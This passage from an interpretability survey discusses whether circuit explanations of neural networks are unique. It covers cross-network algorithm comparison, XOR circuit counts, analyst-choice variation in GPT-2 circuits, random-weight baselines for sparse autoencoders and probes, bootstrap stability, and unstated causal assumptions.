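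They also require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. This is stricter than IIA, which checks only the final output. The translation cost is hard to measure because it depends on who is reading. Gauderis and colleagues suggest minimising the description cost alone, using a measure that favours forms people tend to find simple, such as sparse ones. This works only if the measure matches what people find simple, and the proposal is still theoretical.

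### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without fitting an algorithm to either. For each model, they make variants that should share its algorithm, for example by changing components outside its circuit. They then check whether a variant's activations resemble those of another variant of the same model more than those of the other model. Two sets of activations resemble each other if a linear map can turn one into the other.

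Each round makes this comparison once from each model's side. If $s$ is the number of times the same model's variant is at least as close, over $n$ rounds, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the two models' variants are indistinguishable, $s$ is about half of the $2n$ comparisons and the score is near 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tested this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The transformers used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Models with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the Mary and John task, where earlier work had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia models, scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and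 0.92 within them.

This could let researchers study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one, but it still requires assumptions about the map. Two models that follow the same steps but store a variable in different nonlinear codes could look different. For language models, the method also depends on having already found the right circuit.

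## Several explanations for one behaviour

Rival explanations of the same behaviour can all pass every test a researcher runs. The previous section described an extreme case, where an unrestricted map lets practically any algorithm score perfectly, but ordinary circuits have the same problem. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to one value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if no rival passes the same tests.

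### Two copies of one signal

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1, two nodes $A$ and $B$ both copy it, and the output is $A$ OR $B$, which always equals $X$. A circuit keeps a subset of the nodes and sets the rest to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output, and only the empty circuit fails.

Preferring small circuits makes the problem worse because it rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping the names of the two nodes changes nothing about the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

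Setting a single node by hand does settle the matter:

| Input and intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $X = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $X = 0$, set $A$ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $X = 1$, set $A$ to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} predicts all four outputs. Adding experiments can never increase the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and here two more reduce it from three to one. We know which node to set in this example, but in a large network a second route may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions would reveal it.

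### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it computes XOR. They searched in two ways:

1. They ran every possible sub-network with everything else removed and kept those that got every answer right. For each of these circuits, they listed all the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that fit the neurons' activations.
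2. They started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate steps, keeping only matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, or about 45,500 overall. In the second, Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas, and both fitted, with 159 perfect matches in total.

The numbers are large partly because a neuron's activation is continuous, whereas a logic gate outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.25 as 1, but an AND gate if we raise the threshold to 0.75.

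The totals overstate the disagreement, though. In a second XOR network, two of the listed interpretations differ only in the output gate, which is NOT $u$ in one and (NOT $u$) AND $v$ in the other. Here $u$ is 1 if the inputs are equal, and $v$ is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The gates disagree only if $u$ and $v$ are both 0, which never happens on a real input. Forcing the two neurons into that state would show which gate fits better. Two of the formulas that fitted this network also make the same distinctions in the same neurons and differ only in which value they call 1. Other differences are real. For example, either of two neurons could compute "at least one input is 1", much like $A$ and $B$ above.

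As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match in the second search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, so spare capacity probably explains part of the problem. Language models have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments whether they have more or fewer explanations per behaviour.

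### The same model analysed in thousands of ways

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, so Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched in thousands of defensible ways for the circuit behind the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small. The searches varied the objective for scoring connections, the ablation method, the altered prompts, the output measure, the rule for circuit size, the prompt wording and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

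The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, where overlap means the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. This is well above chance, and the circuits' different sizes account for part of the disagreement. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and even if a 10-connection circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one, their overlap is 0.1%. Nearly a fifth of all pairs had one circuit of each of these sizes.

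Mahale wanted to know whether two analysts would file the same technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, so he used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components take part. The statements differed for 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to a few components, mainly in late layers. When the output measure, the most influential choice, was held fixed, 59% of pairs still disagreed. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

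Circuits with different parts might still do the same job. To check this, Mahale used Cohen's kappa to compare which prompts each circuit got right. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. If two circuits are each right on 90% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of prompts but have a kappa of 0. The circuits in the study agreed on 60% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.015, so they were not interchangeable.

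But many of these circuits don't explain the behaviour. A third of them had only 10 connections, and circuits of that size were right about half the time. Among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, a low kappa mostly means that their few errors fell on different prompts. The study therefore shows how strongly an analyst's choices affect the reported circuit, but not how many different circuits reproduce GPT-2's behaviour well. It also covers only one model and one task.

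### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. Interpretability researchers can make a similar check by applying their methods to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

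In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other texts. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control where every token got a fresh random embedding each time it appeared.

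A random network can have interpretable features because it still receives real text. A given word usually enters the network as the same vector, and random layers may preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. Most features in the random networks responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety. SAEs therefore find something extra in trained models that the usual scores don't measure.

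Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the feature directions started out random and could turn by at most 37 degrees during training. Such baselines scored about as well as normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on changing specific facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, a 37-degree turn is enough for a direction to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at the start, so this baseline can still learn a good deal.

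Their test with known features is more convincing. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, nearly all of them common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features, especially rare ones.

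For probes, *Dead Salmons* proposes a formal test. Run the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 100 random networks matches the real one, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review is positive did better than guessing at every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on random copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. A layer can fail this test even if the information is available in it, because some of that information comes directly from the words.

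The right baseline depends on the claim:

| What to randomise | What beating the baseline suggests |
|---|---|
| All the model's weights | Training contributed to the result |
| All weights except the embeddings | The trained layers add something to the embeddings |
| The labels for a probe | The probe isn't just memorising labels |
| Part of the SAE | Learning the whole dictionary was worthwhile |

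A probe for the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M explained about 45% of the variance using the embeddings alone. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through randomised layers, and the trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. Most of the information the probe found was therefore already in the embeddings, which the model also learned in training. Comparing the probe only with guessing would make it look as if the layers had built up a map of the world.

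### Putting uncertainty on a circuit

A published circuit is usually a single result from a single set of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat it as an estimate and measure its uncertainty with the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until it is as large as the original.
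2. Run the whole circuit search again.
3. Do this 100 times and compute the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

If two circuits of ten connections share eight, they have 12 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. The researchers tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of ten connections would need to share at least nine to reach that.

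Much of the instability starts with the scores for individual connections, which vary across prompts. In GPT-2, the standard deviation of the exact effect of patching a connection was about half the mean. With a gradient approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Any search that keeps only the highest-scoring connections can therefore return different circuits when the average scores differ only slightly.

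More prompts or better estimates can reduce this kind of uncertainty. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that makes circuits more stable when prompts are resampled. It also finds that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. Better estimates can't remove that variation, because it comes from the model itself.

A stable circuit isn't necessarily the only one that explains the behaviour. In the two-copy example, a search that breaks ties alphabetically would return {A} on every bootstrap sample, giving a perfect overlap of 1, even though {B} fits equally well. The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on the sample of prompts. Comparing rival explanations requires interventions for which they predict different results.

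### The audit of unstated assumptions

Inferring a mechanism from an intervention's effect on the output requires assumptions. For a circuit found by patching, these include that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway and that the circuit contains every pathway involved in the behaviour. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether papers state such assumptions.

They first examined ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and causal abstraction. None had a section listing the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as sufficient support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. Only two clearly separated the score from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

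They then had two people code 30 papers. This part is much weaker because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue. They could not have found a dedicated section on assumptions from these, yet Lin and Liu emphasise that none of the 30 papers had one. Lin and Liu count either 19 or 26 papers as relying on a score in place of assumptions, depending on how they resolve disagreements between the coders. The coders' kappa was 0.43 on this question and only 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions.

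The ten papers were also a hand-picked sample, so we can't infer from the audit how common the problem is, but the recommendation doesn't depend on the exact number. Lin and Liu want authors who make a causal claim to list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if it failed. The claim that $A$ alone carries the signal in the two-copy network assumes mainly that no other node carries it. Setting $A$ to 0 when $X$ is 1 tests this assumption, and the output stays at 1, so the assumption is false. Authors could follow this recommendation mechanically, so Lin and Liu say that reviewers should look for real tests.

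### What the replies answer

One reply is that descriptions at different levels need not conflict. This resolves much of the conflict between the heuristic and rotation accounts of addition, and may help with the clock and the pizza. But it doesn't help us choose between {A} and {B}, which describe the same nodes in the same terms. It also doesn't remove the conflicts Méloux and colleagues found, because they deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and way of simplifying.

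A coarser description can sometimes avoid the need to choose between explanations. "This layer copies $X$ and passes it on" is true however the nodes divide the computation, but it doesn't identify which node to edit.

Another reply is that the model itself may be redundant. If $A$ and $B$ are each sufficient, then a correct explanation includes both, and {A} and {B} are each incomplete. GPT-2's backup heads make this plausible. Redundancy can explain why many different circuits reproduce the same output, but not why a random network has interpretable features or why a circuit changes when the prompts are resampled. It also doesn't resolve the conflict when two explanations give the same neuron different roles.

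An explanation can be useful without being unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different basic entities but make the same predictions. People who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation, provided they test the one they have for that purpose. In the two-copy network, either {A} or {B} is enough to predict the output, but both explanations would mislead someone who wants to switch the output off, because deleting either node alone doesn't change it.

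Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* (a different paper from Lin and Liu's, which has the same short title) that success in one setting doesn't tell us when a method will work in another. They compare rival explanations to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, two explanations that have worked equally well so far can fail differently under a new kind of input or intervention.

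Tests of usefulness also need a baseline, or a chance finding could pass for a useful one. Marks and colleagues included such baselines in their SHIFT experiment. Their feature labels were useful for removing gender bias from a classifier, even though other features or neurons might have described the classifier equally well.
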